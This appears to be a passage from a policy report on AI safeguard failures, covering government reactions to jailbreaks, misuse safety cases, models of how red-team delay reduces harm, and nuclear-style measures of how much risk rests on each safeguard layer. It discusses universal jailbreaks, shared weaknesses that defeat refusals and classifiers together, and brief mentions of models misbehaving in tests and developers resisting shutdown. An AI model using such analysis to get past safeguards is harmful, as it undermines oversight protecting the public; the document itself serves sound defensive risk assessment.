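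Deliberate overreaction can work. Maor and colleagues point out that leaders may want to restore confidence within days during a panic. In July 2012 Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The bank announced a plan to buy struggling governments' bonds without a fixed limit, and markets calmed even though it never bought any under that plan.

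Motives are hard to prove, but Maor and colleagues suggest that an overreaction is probably deliberate if policymakers regard the response as overwhelming, commit a credibly large amount of resources to it, and carry it out as planned. The Fable 5 order fits this description poorly because officials first asked for a voluntary withdrawal, they put the order together within a day, and few voters had heard of the jailbreak.

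### Failures that change little

Governments often do very little after a failure, and sometimes a failure may even slow them down. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Defocusing disasters?*, model how this could happen with climate disasters. A disaster makes people more worried about the climate, so they want stronger laws to cut emissions. But it also destroys output, and the government has to pay for rebuilding. In the simplest version of the model, a disaster increases efforts to cut emissions only if:

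βακθψ > γδK₀

The left side represents alarm. It grows with the weight voters give to the future (β), the effect of emission cuts on climate risk (α), the effect of that risk on the chance of another disaster (κ), people's tendency to overweight recent events (θ), and the amount a disaster adds to future risk (ψ). On the right side, δK₀ is the output the disaster destroys, and γ reflects how much more each unit of income matters when people have less of it. A more severe disaster destroys more output (a larger δ), so beyond some point it weakens climate policy even though the public is more worried than before.

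This conclusion partly results from the simplification. The formula includes severity only on the cost side, but a worse disaster would presumably also cause more alarm.

Galanis and colleagues illustrate the idea with the storms that hit Western Europe in early 1990. Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had far more disasters that year than usual. Over the following decade, they each passed about 0.3 fewer climate laws, on average, than the rest of Western Europe. The paper presents this as an illustration, not as proof of cause. The example rests on four countries and one cluster of storms, and the count of laws seems incomplete because it shows none in the four countries until 1997, although Denmark introduced a tax on carbon dioxide in 1992. Cutting emissions is also an indirect response to a storm, and the same governments may have spent more on flood defences.

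A bypassed safeguard seldom destroys much property, so the costs in the formula would usually be small. But Galanis and colleagues suggest that a crisis uses up officials' attention as well as money. This could easily happen after a bypass, when the people best able to improve the rules are busy with repairs.

Software security is a closer comparison. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled a substantial part of the early internet. Serious failures continued for decades, and in 2017 NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine, caused damage that the White House put at $10 billion. For most of this time, software makers had few legal duties to make ordinary products secure, and their licence terms usually protected them from lawsuits. American states did require companies to tell customers about stolen data, but that rule applied to whoever held the data. The European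 Union adopted a general law on the security of digital products only in 2024, and gave companies until December 2027 to meet most of its requirements.

People had made many proposals for tighter rules. Bruce Schneier, for example, had argued for years that software makers should be liable for insecure products. But people could blame the attackers, the losses were spread across many victims, few people died, and makers could often repair a flaw within days. Most jailbreaks share these features, so we should expect most of them to lead to a repair and no new law.

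Governments have also underreacted for long periods to much greater harms. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how calls for more evidence helped delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. The US Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, but Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes until 2009. Casper and colleagues worry that AI policy will go the same way, and want the first rules to help governments find and study the risks.

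An AI disaster might not make developers more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which developers choose between leading and following. A disaster would harm leaders and followers equally, so a higher estimate of that harm does not change which position is better. A developer that thinks its system is safer than its rival's may even speed up. In this model, a warning helps only if it leads to something that changes the payoffs, such as liability for harm. The assumption that everyone suffers equally is strong, because a developer that causes a disaster would probably lose more customers than its rivals.

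Nobody has counted whether governments overreact more often than they underreact.

### The theories and the cases

Each theory implies something about what should happen after a bypass. The table sets these expectations against the cases.

| Theory | What to expect after a bypass | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focusing events | Sudden, visible harm brings more change than possible harm | The Grok images and the EU ban | Fable 5, where nobody had shown any harm |
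| Policy windows | Rules follow if a proposal is ready and politicians want it | The nudifier ban, which joined a package already in Parliament | Fable 5, where officials improvised |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Little happens for years, then a lot changes at once | Airport security after September 2001 | DNA screening, which tightened in steps over two decades |
| Availability cascades | Publicity matters more than the size of the danger | Body scanners after the failed bombing of 2009 | GAO's chatbot tests, which have changed no rules so far |
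| Risk-regulation reflex | Officials quickly impose a rule that costs too much | The Fable 5 order | The Hugging Face break-in, after which federal agencies gave advice |
| Ratchet | Officials relax the rules later, but not completely | Fable 5, where promises of early access outlasted the export controls | Key escrow, which the government gave up entirely |
| Deliberate overreaction | Leaders who need votes choose severe, visible measures | No clear case | Fable 5, where officials first asked for a voluntary withdrawal |

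Some of these cases match their theories only loosely, and several would fit more than one. Policy windows seem to explain the new laws best. Fable 5 is the hardest to match because most of the theories are about how the public and legislatures react, but a few officials with export powers could act without waiting for either.

### The selection problem

The cases in the table are a poor guide to how often a bypass leads to tighter rules. Suppose governments ignored 980 out of 1,000 bypasses and tightened the rules after the other 20. Someone who studied only those 20 would find escalation every time, even though it followed 2% of all bypasses.

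People remember cases like airport checks and Fable 5 largely because governments responded to them. Many other AI failures have been forgotten. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but the model was still publicly available two months later, when the US government shut down Fable 5 over what Anthropic called a narrow jailbreak.

Well-known cases can show how escalation happens, and a clear exception counts against any theory that is supposed to apply everywhere, but these cases cannot establish what causes escalation. If every famous case had heavy press coverage, the coverage might seem to be the cause, although failures that did not lead to tighter rules may have received just as much. Theories based on famous crises have the same weakness. Higgs studied wars and a depression, and Kuran and Sunstein studied well-known scares. Birkland's comparison is less affected by this because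 it includes disasters that had little effect on policy.

A sound study would list the failures before looking at the responses. A researcher could start with a company's records of reported jailbreaks and follow each one for several years. Disaster researchers have done something similar. Otto and colleagues, cited by Galanis and colleagues, studied 85 countries and found that the frequency and severity of natural hazards were generally not associated with improvements in policies to reduce disaster risk. If safeguards are similar, the typical bypass leads to very little change in policy, and the cases in the table are unusual.

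### Whether overstated confidence makes the reaction stronger

The most important hypothesis for companies that rely on a safeguard is that exaggerating its strength leads to a harsher response when it fails. This is plausible because a failure is more surprising if experts had ruled it out, and it makes people doubt the experts' other claims. Officials who repeated the assurance in public also have to explain why they believed it.

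In the closest experiment, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*). Half read that the vaccine was 60% effective and would significantly reduce infections. The rest read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that it would hopefully reduce infections. Everyone was then told that, according to the best research, it was closer to 40% effective.

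The groups trusted the government representative equally after the announcement. After the bad news, trust fell about a third of a standard deviation further among people who had read the confident version. Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further. Part of the difference may have come from the numbers, since 40% is closer to a range that starts at 50% than to a flat 60%.

Other research mostly supports this. *Expectation setting and retrospective voting* (Malhotra and Margalit, 2014) found in experiments on voters that leaders who set high expectations lost support when results fell short. This happened when the leaders controlled the outcome, and also when they had little control but voters treated the forecast as a sign of their judgement. Optimism was purely beneficial only when neither condition held. In an interview for *Political Machinations* (Chipman, 2016), Malhotra calls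 optimism "a double-edged sword". AI developers have a lot of control over their own safeguards, so they should expect to lose support if they make promises they cannot keep.

Broken promises seem to reduce trust in robots too. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its first failure. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) also reports that robots lose more trust after breaking a promise than after trying simpler ways of making amends.

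Admitting uncertainty does not always help. Batteux and colleagues mention a study of geological forecasts in which it made no difference to credibility after an unlikely event. In another study, investors lost trust in forecasters who had hidden their uncertainty, but they kept their money invested, so a loss of trust need not change what people do. Admitting uncertainty can also do harm at the start. In an earlier experiment on an imaginary pandemic, vague and highly uncertain announcements reduced both trust and willingness to be vaccinated.

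None of these studies tested a safeguard, and none measured whether a government tightened its rules. The hypothesis therefore has support only by analogy.

The cases offer little evidence that governments respond more strongly when a company has boasted about its safeguards. xAI had hardly boasted about Grok's safeguards, and Europe still responded with a ban. Anthropic had admitted at launch that its safeguards were imperfect, and had emphasized the danger of its models more than the strength of its filters. A government that believes a product is very dangerous may react strongly to any failure, however modestly the company described its safeguards.

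Exaggerating safety carries a clearer legal risk, whether or not overconfidence makes governments angrier. California's case against OpenAI rests partly on the allegation that the company misled the public about safety, and a business that makes accurate statements is much less exposed to such a claim.

Researchers could easily test this directly by telling one group of people that a company called its filter unbeatable, and another that the company expected occasional failures. Both groups would read about the same bypass and choose between a repair, a temporary pause and a ban. Ideally, the participants would include officials who make such decisions, because the people who shut down Fable 5 did not consult the public.

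## How safety cases argue that safeguards are good enough

A safety case is an argument that a product's safeguards make it safe enough to sell. A test result such as "no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours" doesn't settle that question on its own. The safety case starts from a claim about harm and works down to the tests, estimates and promises that support it.

### Two arguments about misuse

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (April 2025), describes two kinds of safety case for misuse, which it calls "inability" and "red teamed".

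In an inability case, the developer argues that the model is too weak to help anybody cause severe harm. Testers switch off its safeguards, give it tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and check that it fails. In a red-teamed case, the developer accepts that the model could help and argues that the safeguards stop attackers from getting that help. The evidence comes from a red team, people who attack the safeguards on the developer's behalf.

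Only the red-teamed case depends on the safeguards working. If somebody publishes a jailbreak that removes all of a model's restrictions, that case loses its main support. An inability case still holds, because it was already about the unrestricted model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains both arguments. For Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, Anthropic argues that attackers would gain little even from full access. For the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, it relies on classifiers and other protections. The same jailbreak would therefore matter much more for Opus 4.6, and a regulator who knew which argument covered which model could respond accordingly.

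A safety case for a single model may need to argue both that its safeguards work and that it lacks certain capabilities. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons, but judges that it falls short of the threshold for new ones. Bypassing the biology safeguards on such a model would undermine the case about known weapons but not the case about new ones, which rests on the model's limited capability.

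Inability cases fail when users get more out of a model than the testers did. Shah and colleagues mention researchers who improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with techniques such as giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step. Developers therefore leave a margin below the capability level they consider dangerous, to give themselves time to prepare safeguards.

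In the red-teamed argument, a red team can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "more research is needed to relate that to overall risk". A month later, Clymer and colleagues proposed a way to relate the two.

### The claims in the example case

Clymer and colleagues wrote their safety case for an imaginary AI assistant. The case's top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. The developer chooses the amount and the unit, such as deaths per year or financial damage. Expected harm is an average over everything that might happen, so the claim allows for a small chance of a disaster.

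The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. This person follows one particular route to large-scale harm, and the effort counts as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. The top claim needs five others to be true:

1. The assistant could push the risk above the limit only by helping novices along this route.
2. The developer's tests do not overestimate the safeguards.
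3. Judging by those tests, the risk will stay below the limit for at least the next month.
4. If the risk starts to rise towards the limit, the developer will correct the problem within a month.
5. The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

The first of these is itself an inability argument, that is, a claim that the model cannot help experts cause harm or enable harm by any other route. It can fail even when nobody bypasses the safeguards, because the model may turn out to be useful to experts too.

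### From testers' hours to expected harm

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers what a novice would need to ask. Red-team members try to get the assistant to answer them, and graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unrestricted model). For each red-team member, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent getting past the safeguards.

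The rules favour the testers, so the results are more likely to overestimate the risk than underestimate it. Testers can take the requests in any order and learn the score of each answer. They can use anything a novice could find or buy, including jailbreaks for sale online. The developer hires them for their skill, pays them more for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company. Instead of banning a tester's account, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds the time a novice would need to get a new one.

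The next step is to estimate how much harm this delay prevents. The expected harm in a year is:

expected harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that somebody succeeds after spending time t. The developer calculates the harm with and without the assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds.

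Experts estimate p(t) for an assistant without safeguards. To get the chance of success with safeguards, g(t), they add the delay that the red team measured:

g(r/Q + E(r)) = p(r/Q)

An attacker who needs answers to r requests and can use Q answers a day would spend r/Q days with an unrestricted assistant. Safeguards add E(r) days but don't change the chance of success for an attacker who persists. In this model, safeguards reduce harm only because the longer attempt makes some people give up.

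As an invented example, suppose ten people a year make an attempt. With an unrestricted assistant, anyone who keeps going for 30 days has a 10% chance of success, and anyone who stops sooner fails. If five of the ten last 30 days, the expected number of successes is 0.5 a year. Now suppose safeguards add 60 days, so the same 10% chance takes 90 days of work. If only one person lasts that long, the expected number falls to 0.1. If all five do, it stays at 0.5, and the safeguards have only delayed the successes.

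Whether safeguards are good enough depends as much on how long attackers will keep trying as on the safeguards themselves. A developer can measure its safeguards, but it has to ask experts to estimate attackers' patience, and they have few real cases to go on.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and admit that some are false:

- Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
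- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
- They want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

They argue that the developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. This works better for some assumptions than for others. Attempts are not independent if attackers share jailbreaks, because one attacker may spend 60 days finding a jailbreak that the next can use immediately, just as one program unlocked DVDs for everybody. The red team can allow for this by looking for jailbreaks that others have published or put up for sale. It is harder to allow for an assistant that encourages attempts by people who would otherwise never have tried, because the model assumes a fixed number of attempts.

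An attacker stopped by one developer's excellent safeguards may also switch to a competitor's model. The research group FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for different models and finds that safeguards vary greatly.

### After the release

Many more people can attack a model once it is public, so the developer in the example keeps its red team working and pays outsiders who report jailbreaks. Each new jailbreak lowers the measured delay and raises the estimated risk. If the estimate is approaching the limit, the developer has a month to act and can restrict access as a last resort.

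To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. In the example, the risk then rises quickly but still takes three months to cross the limit, which leaves two months to spare. Novices may need months to complete an attempt, which gives the developer time to react.

These figures only illustrate the method. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, and the three months follow from the settings they chose. They also assume the jailbreak does not change how often people make attempts. If news of the jailbreak attracted many more attackers, the risk would cross the limit sooner.

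The argument also works only for slow harms. If an attacker could do serious damage within days, a month would be far too long. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open question. This limits how much the method could have helped with Fable 5, because a cyberattack can take much less time than making a biological weapon.

Bounties depend on paying more for a jailbreak than an attacker would. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak of its biology classifiers, which is more than the hypothetical novice could afford. But a seller could find a richer buyer or sell the same jailbreak several times, so Anthropic watches for signs that jailbreaks are worth more elsewhere.

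### Defeaters and confidence

A defeater is a reason which, if true, would undermine a claim in a safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three types. Each could threaten the claim that the red team is better at finding jailbreaks than a novice, as these invented examples show:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An untrained teenager finds in an afternoon what the red team missed.
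- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The testers exaggerated their qualifications.
- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. The testers' qualifications are real, but they are for a different kind of attack.

Barrett and colleagues work through part of a hypothetical inability case about cyberattacks. One claim is that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The evidence includes a successful test of the emergency procedure. The defeater is that staff might not follow the procedure under real pressure, when a shutdown would cost the company money.

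To estimate how likely such defeaters are, Barrett and colleagues asked a panel of 50 simulated experts, all copies of one small AI model. The panel put the chance that developers have an incentive to avoid shutdowns at 67%. It gave similar answers each time they ran it, but this shows only that the method is repeatable, since copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes.

This example complicates the division between the two kinds of case, because its argument about inability also depends on an emergency procedure. The developer argues that the model is too weak to help with known attacks, but relies on a shutdown to deal with unknown ones. The example also includes the claim that no new kind of cyberattack has ever caused more than $1 billion of damage within a week of its detection. The NotPetya attack of 2017 is an obvious candidate for a rebutting defeater (evidence that the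 claim is false), but a critic would have to show that more than $1 billion of its $10 billion in damage occurred in that first week.

Small doubts also add up. If a conclusion needs several independent claims to be true, the confidence in it is the product of the confidence in each:

P(conclusion) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × … × P(claim n)

The example has seven components. To be 95% confident of the conclusion, the developer must be about 99.3% confident of each one, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. At 90% each, confidence in the conclusion falls to 48%. Adding up the doubts is a more cautious method, but it gives almost the same requirement, because seven doubts of 0.7% come to about 5%. A complete case has many more components. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that sure of a claim about the future, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable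 product.

A safety case is stronger if separate lines of evidence support the same claim, because the claim can still hold if one line fails. A weaker claim is also easier to support. A developer can be more confident that the risk is below some limit than that there is no risk, and Clymer and colleagues built their case around such a limit.

Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical confidence and only one had a positive view. Even the creators of Assurance 2.0, the method Barrett and colleagues used, think the absolute figures mean little. They recommend using the figures to compare arguments and to find claims that need more work. This seems right, because a developer can learn which claim is weakest without believing that confidence in it is exactly 48%.

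Assurance 2.0 also treats a claim as unsupported if a doubt about it is unresolved, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. This rule is sensible before a release, but it is a poor guide after a failure because it leads to the same verdict for a trivial flaw as for a disastrous one. An estimate of expected harm can distinguish between them.

### Keeping a case up to date

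A safety case can become false even if the product doesn't change, because attackers learn. In the example case, a new jailbreak changes the measured delay, and the developer recalculates the risk. The other claims are harder to correct, because the red team's results would not reveal that attackers had become more patient or that the list of harmful requests was out of date.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates for dynamic safety cases, which change with the evidence. To maintain one, a developer has to collect data from the running product, check it, and track which version of the argument it supports. According to the paper, live systems produce too much evidence to handle, and arguments are difficult to revise automatically when a model's behaviour changes. Developers would also have to agree on which data to trust.

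Anthropic's risk reports are a slower and simpler version. The company expects to publish one every three to six months, and its August 2026 report covers events up to 15 July. In that report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent incidents. But the dispute over Fable 5 moved too fast for a report every few months to have settled it.

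Safeguards also change. In May 2025 Anthropic described using powerful classifiers to search past conversations for jailbreaks. By February 2026 it had made this a lower priority because the results were not useful enough to act on. Whoever maintains a safety case has to notice such changes and check every claim that relied on the earlier version of the safeguard.

Barrett and colleagues describe a problem that better software would not solve. Developers monitor a released model to catch dangers they did not foresee, but nobody can be sure of recognising such dangers. One answer is to rely less on detection and more on resilience, so that society can withstand an attack that gets through.

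### Nimrod and the danger of paperwork

The Nimrod aircraft that exploded over Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case, which *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, drew it up with a Ministry of Defence team, and QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser. It cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Most of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as form-filling.

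The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident, and warns of a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe. But Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Both views can be right, because a bad safety case may have been worse than none if it reassured people who would otherwise have inspected the pipes.

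Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", but Feakins and colleagues report that authorities including the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. A new name would probably have done little to change the assumption that the aircraft was already safe. AI developers could easily make the same assumption about their models, since each release without a catastrophe makes the next one look safer, even though it is more capable.

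### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that AI safety cases rest mostly on tests that found nothing terrible. They argue that an aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the evidence.

They want developers to first list the hazards, then remove each one if possible, reduce those that remain, and record who accepted the remaining risk and why. Their example covers a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction and a model that behaves well in tests while pursuing other aims. For each hazard, the developer has to present evidence from development, release and use. It might have to explain, for instance, why it left certain material in the training data.

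Clymer and colleagues can reply that they described only part of a developer's defences, and that they call a safety case "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification". They also mention filtering the training data, but say it is unclear how well this works. A more general reply is that AI developers have to depend on tests more than engineers do, because engineers usually understand why a part fails, while AI developers often cannot predict how a training decision will affect a model. Feakins and colleagues partly agree. They doubt that mathematical proofs of safety could work for such complex systems, and think the existing tests could form important parts of a full case.

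The critics have the stronger argument about safeguards that a safety case depends on. If a developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, it would rely much less on its filters. But a developer that starts its safety case from a finished model never has to explain why it relies on them so heavily.

According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This is a good answer if a company develops the case alongside the product, but not if it writes the case after deciding to release.

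### Developers as their own judges

AI developers usually write their own safety cases, and wanting to release their products can bias them. Barrett and colleagues compare these developers to defence lawyers, whose bias does little harm as long as a prosecutor argues the other side. They recommend that people within the team, elsewhere in the company and outside it challenge the safety case. In one of their examples, external reviewers found that a missile defence system was at risk of launching by accident.

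People who challenge a safety case need both the information to find faults and a reason to look for them. Having outsiders write the case would not solve the problem, since Haddon-Cave criticised the Ministry of Defence for routinely leaving safety cases to industry. An independent adviser is not enough either, because the Nimrod had one.

Anthropic has given some outsiders this access. It showed the redacted text of its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) to an internal stress-testing team and to METR, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR later reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 report on AI models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The conclusion could still be true, but the review shows that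 outsiders can reject a developer's argument. The review did not cover the argument about jailbreaks.

Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an external review of any risk report. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not request one for the August report.

Outsiders without special access can check very little. Anthropic told members of Congress that its normal safeguards would have prevented three incidents in which its models misbehaved during tests. The Office of Rep. Casar replied that this is "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withholds its logs. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of the safeguards would help attackers. That risk is a reason to give reviewers confidential access, as Anthropic did with METR, rather than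 to go without reviewers.

### The day after a safeguard fails

Safety cases contain much more about how safeguards prevent harm than about what happens when they fail. Clymer and colleagues promise a correction within a month and suggest that developers practise making it. They do not specify who decides to restrict access, which users would lose it or when they would get it back. Their evidence that the developer will act is the developer's own policy. As in Barrett and colleagues' example, one defeater is that staff might not follow the policy when a shutdown would cost the company money.

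Anthropic's February report is more detailed about ordinary repairs. The response to a jailbreak depends on how widely known it is, how well it works, what a repair would cost, and how much it would inconvenience legitimate users. The report gives no deadline for repairs, but it repeats an earlier forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If they became far more common, the company would "consider costly remediations".

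That forecast allows for anyone being able to bypass the safeguards up to a fifth of the time. Anthropic considers this tolerable for biological weapons because a novice would need help over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for a day is of limited use. As of February, it knew of no such public jailbreak since May 2025, but fixing the ones testers found privately had taken longer than it hoped. The published text does not explain what the costly remediations would be, though Anthropic removed some passages for safety reasons, so a fuller plan may exist.

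Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy contains the company's own rules for dangerous models. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026, and an April update added that the company remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it. This is less definite than the original commitment because it leaves the decision to whoever is in charge at the time.

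Anthropic and the US government had no agreed plan for responding to a bypass when the dispute over Fable 5 began. A safety case could have supplied the evidence for such a plan, but only if officials had seen it and accepted its threat model beforehand.

Some failures also go unnoticed for a long time. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that its biology classifiers had not run on some of its traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the number of conversations affected. The danger may have been slight, since contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, but none of them would have needed a jailbreak to get past classifiers that were not running. The lapse is a defeater for the claim that safeguards will stay in place, which Clymer and colleagues support with little more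 than the developer's commitments and the view that no outsider is likely to remove them. The February report, published during those eleven months, describes regular tests to confirm that the classifiers block the same content on Anthropic's own service and on two cloud platforms.

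## Calculating how much depends on each safeguard

A developer that finds a gap in its protections, as Anthropic did with its biology classifiers, has to work out how much danger the gap created. Nuclear engineers have a method for this, which Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. That study broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the probabilities into an overall risk. An analyst can remove one safeguard from such a model and calculate how much the risk rises.

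An AI safety case could include the same arithmetic, but people who recommend layered safeguards seldom do it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

### Two measures from nuclear safety

Risk achievement worth compares the risk without a safeguard to the normal risk:

risk achievement worth = risk with the safeguard failed ÷ normal risk

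A value of 1 means that losing the safeguard would not change the risk, and a value of 100 means that losing it would multiply the risk by 100. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defined the measure for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to show which parts of a plant most need maintenance and checks.

Fussell-Vesely importance, which takes its name from two engineers, is the share of the normal risk that involves a safeguard's failure:

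Fussell-Vesely importance = (normal risk − risk if the safeguard never failed) ÷ normal risk

According to the NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, an analyst calculates how much depends on a safeguard by setting its chance of failure to zero and seeing how much of the risk disappears.

The two measures can differ widely for the same safeguard. A bank's vault door hardly ever fails, so few of the bank's losses involve it and its Fussell-Vesely importance is low. But leaving the door open would be ruinous, so its risk achievement worth is high. The bank would therefore gain much more from making sure that somebody locks the door than from strengthening it.

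### An illustrative example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to use an AI model to cause serious harm. Each attempt is a person's whole effort, including retries. The model's training to refuse stops 90% of attempts, a classifier stops 99%, and account monitoring stops 90%. If the three layers work independently, the expected number of successes is:

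1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year

That is one success every ten years. The next table shows what happens if layers fail completely.

| What fails | Expected successes a year | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 1 |
| Refusals | 1 | 10 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 10 |
| Classifier | 10 | 100 |
| Refusals and classifier | 100 | 1,000 |

A developer can use these figures to work out which safeguards are load-bearing. If the safety case sets a limit of two successes a year, the developer could lose either the refusals or the monitoring and stay within the limit, but not the classifier, so only the classifier would be load-bearing. With a limit of half a success a year, all three would be.

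A safeguard can have a high risk achievement worth because it works well. If the developer improved the classifier until it stopped 99.9% of attempts, the normal risk would fall to 0.01 successes a year, and the classifier's risk achievement worth would rise to 1,000. Losing the classifier would still lead to ten successes a year, so the ratio would have risen only because the product became safer. A safety case should therefore also give the difference in risk, here about ten successes a year, which matters more to the public than the ratio.

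Fussell-Vesely importance is 100% for each of these three layers, because every success has to get past all of them, so it can't be used to compare them. The measure becomes useful when there is another route to the same harm. Suppose thieves could also steal a copy of the model and run it without any safeguards, and that this adds 0.3 expected successes a year. The total is now 0.4, and each layer's importance falls to 25%. Even a perfect classifier would remove only a quarter of the risk, so the developer should probably spend its next dollar on preventing theft. It still needs to maintain the classifier, because losing it would multiply the total risk by about 26.

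The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has warned against relying too heavily on such measures. Its *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) points out that analysts usually calculate them for one component at a time, but a group of components can matter even when no single member does. In the example, the refusals seem only modestly important alone, but losing them together with the classifier multiplies the risk by 1,000. The committee also called the choice of measures "somewhat arbitrary". Some nuclear analysts put a component in the top category if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 10%, or if its risk achievement worth exceeds 100, while others use different cut-offs. Analysts need a cut-off when there are thousands of components, but an AI developer with half a dozen safeguards can publish the figures for all of them and for the important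 combinations.

### When layers fail together

The first estimate depended on independence, which means that getting past one layer makes an attacker no more likely to get past the next. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on safety lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, treats a shared weakness as a separate way for two barriers to fail. In numbers:

chance that both fail = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

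Here c is the chance that the shared weakness defeats both barriers, and q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each fails independently. Suppose 1% of attempts exploit a weakness that defeats both the refusals and the classifier. The chance that both fail then rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and expected successes to about 1.1 a year, eleven times the first estimate.

Testing one layer at a time would hardly reveal a weakness that both layers share. The refusals would stop 89.1% of attempts instead of 90%, and the classifier would stop 98% instead of 99%. Few developers would be alarmed by either drop. To find the weakness, a developer has to run the same attempts against both layers and count how many get past both.

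Engineers often describe shared weaknesses with the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failures into those that happen alone and those that strike every similar component at once. The share that strikes them all is β. For two identical filters that each miss a fraction Q of attempts:

chance that both miss = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If each filter misses 1% of attempts and β, the share of those misses common to all the filters, is 10%, then two filters will both miss about 0.108% of attempts. If the filters were independent, both would miss only 0.01%, so a fairly small overlap makes the joint miss rate almost eleven times higher. Adding a third identical filter would lower the rate only to 0.1%, because almost all the remaining misses are common to every copy. A developer should therefore reduce β rather than add more filters.

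The model works better for identical components than for different ones. In the main example, the shared misses make up about half of the classifier's misses but only 9% of the refusals' misses, so no single β describes both. The NRC uses a more detailed method.

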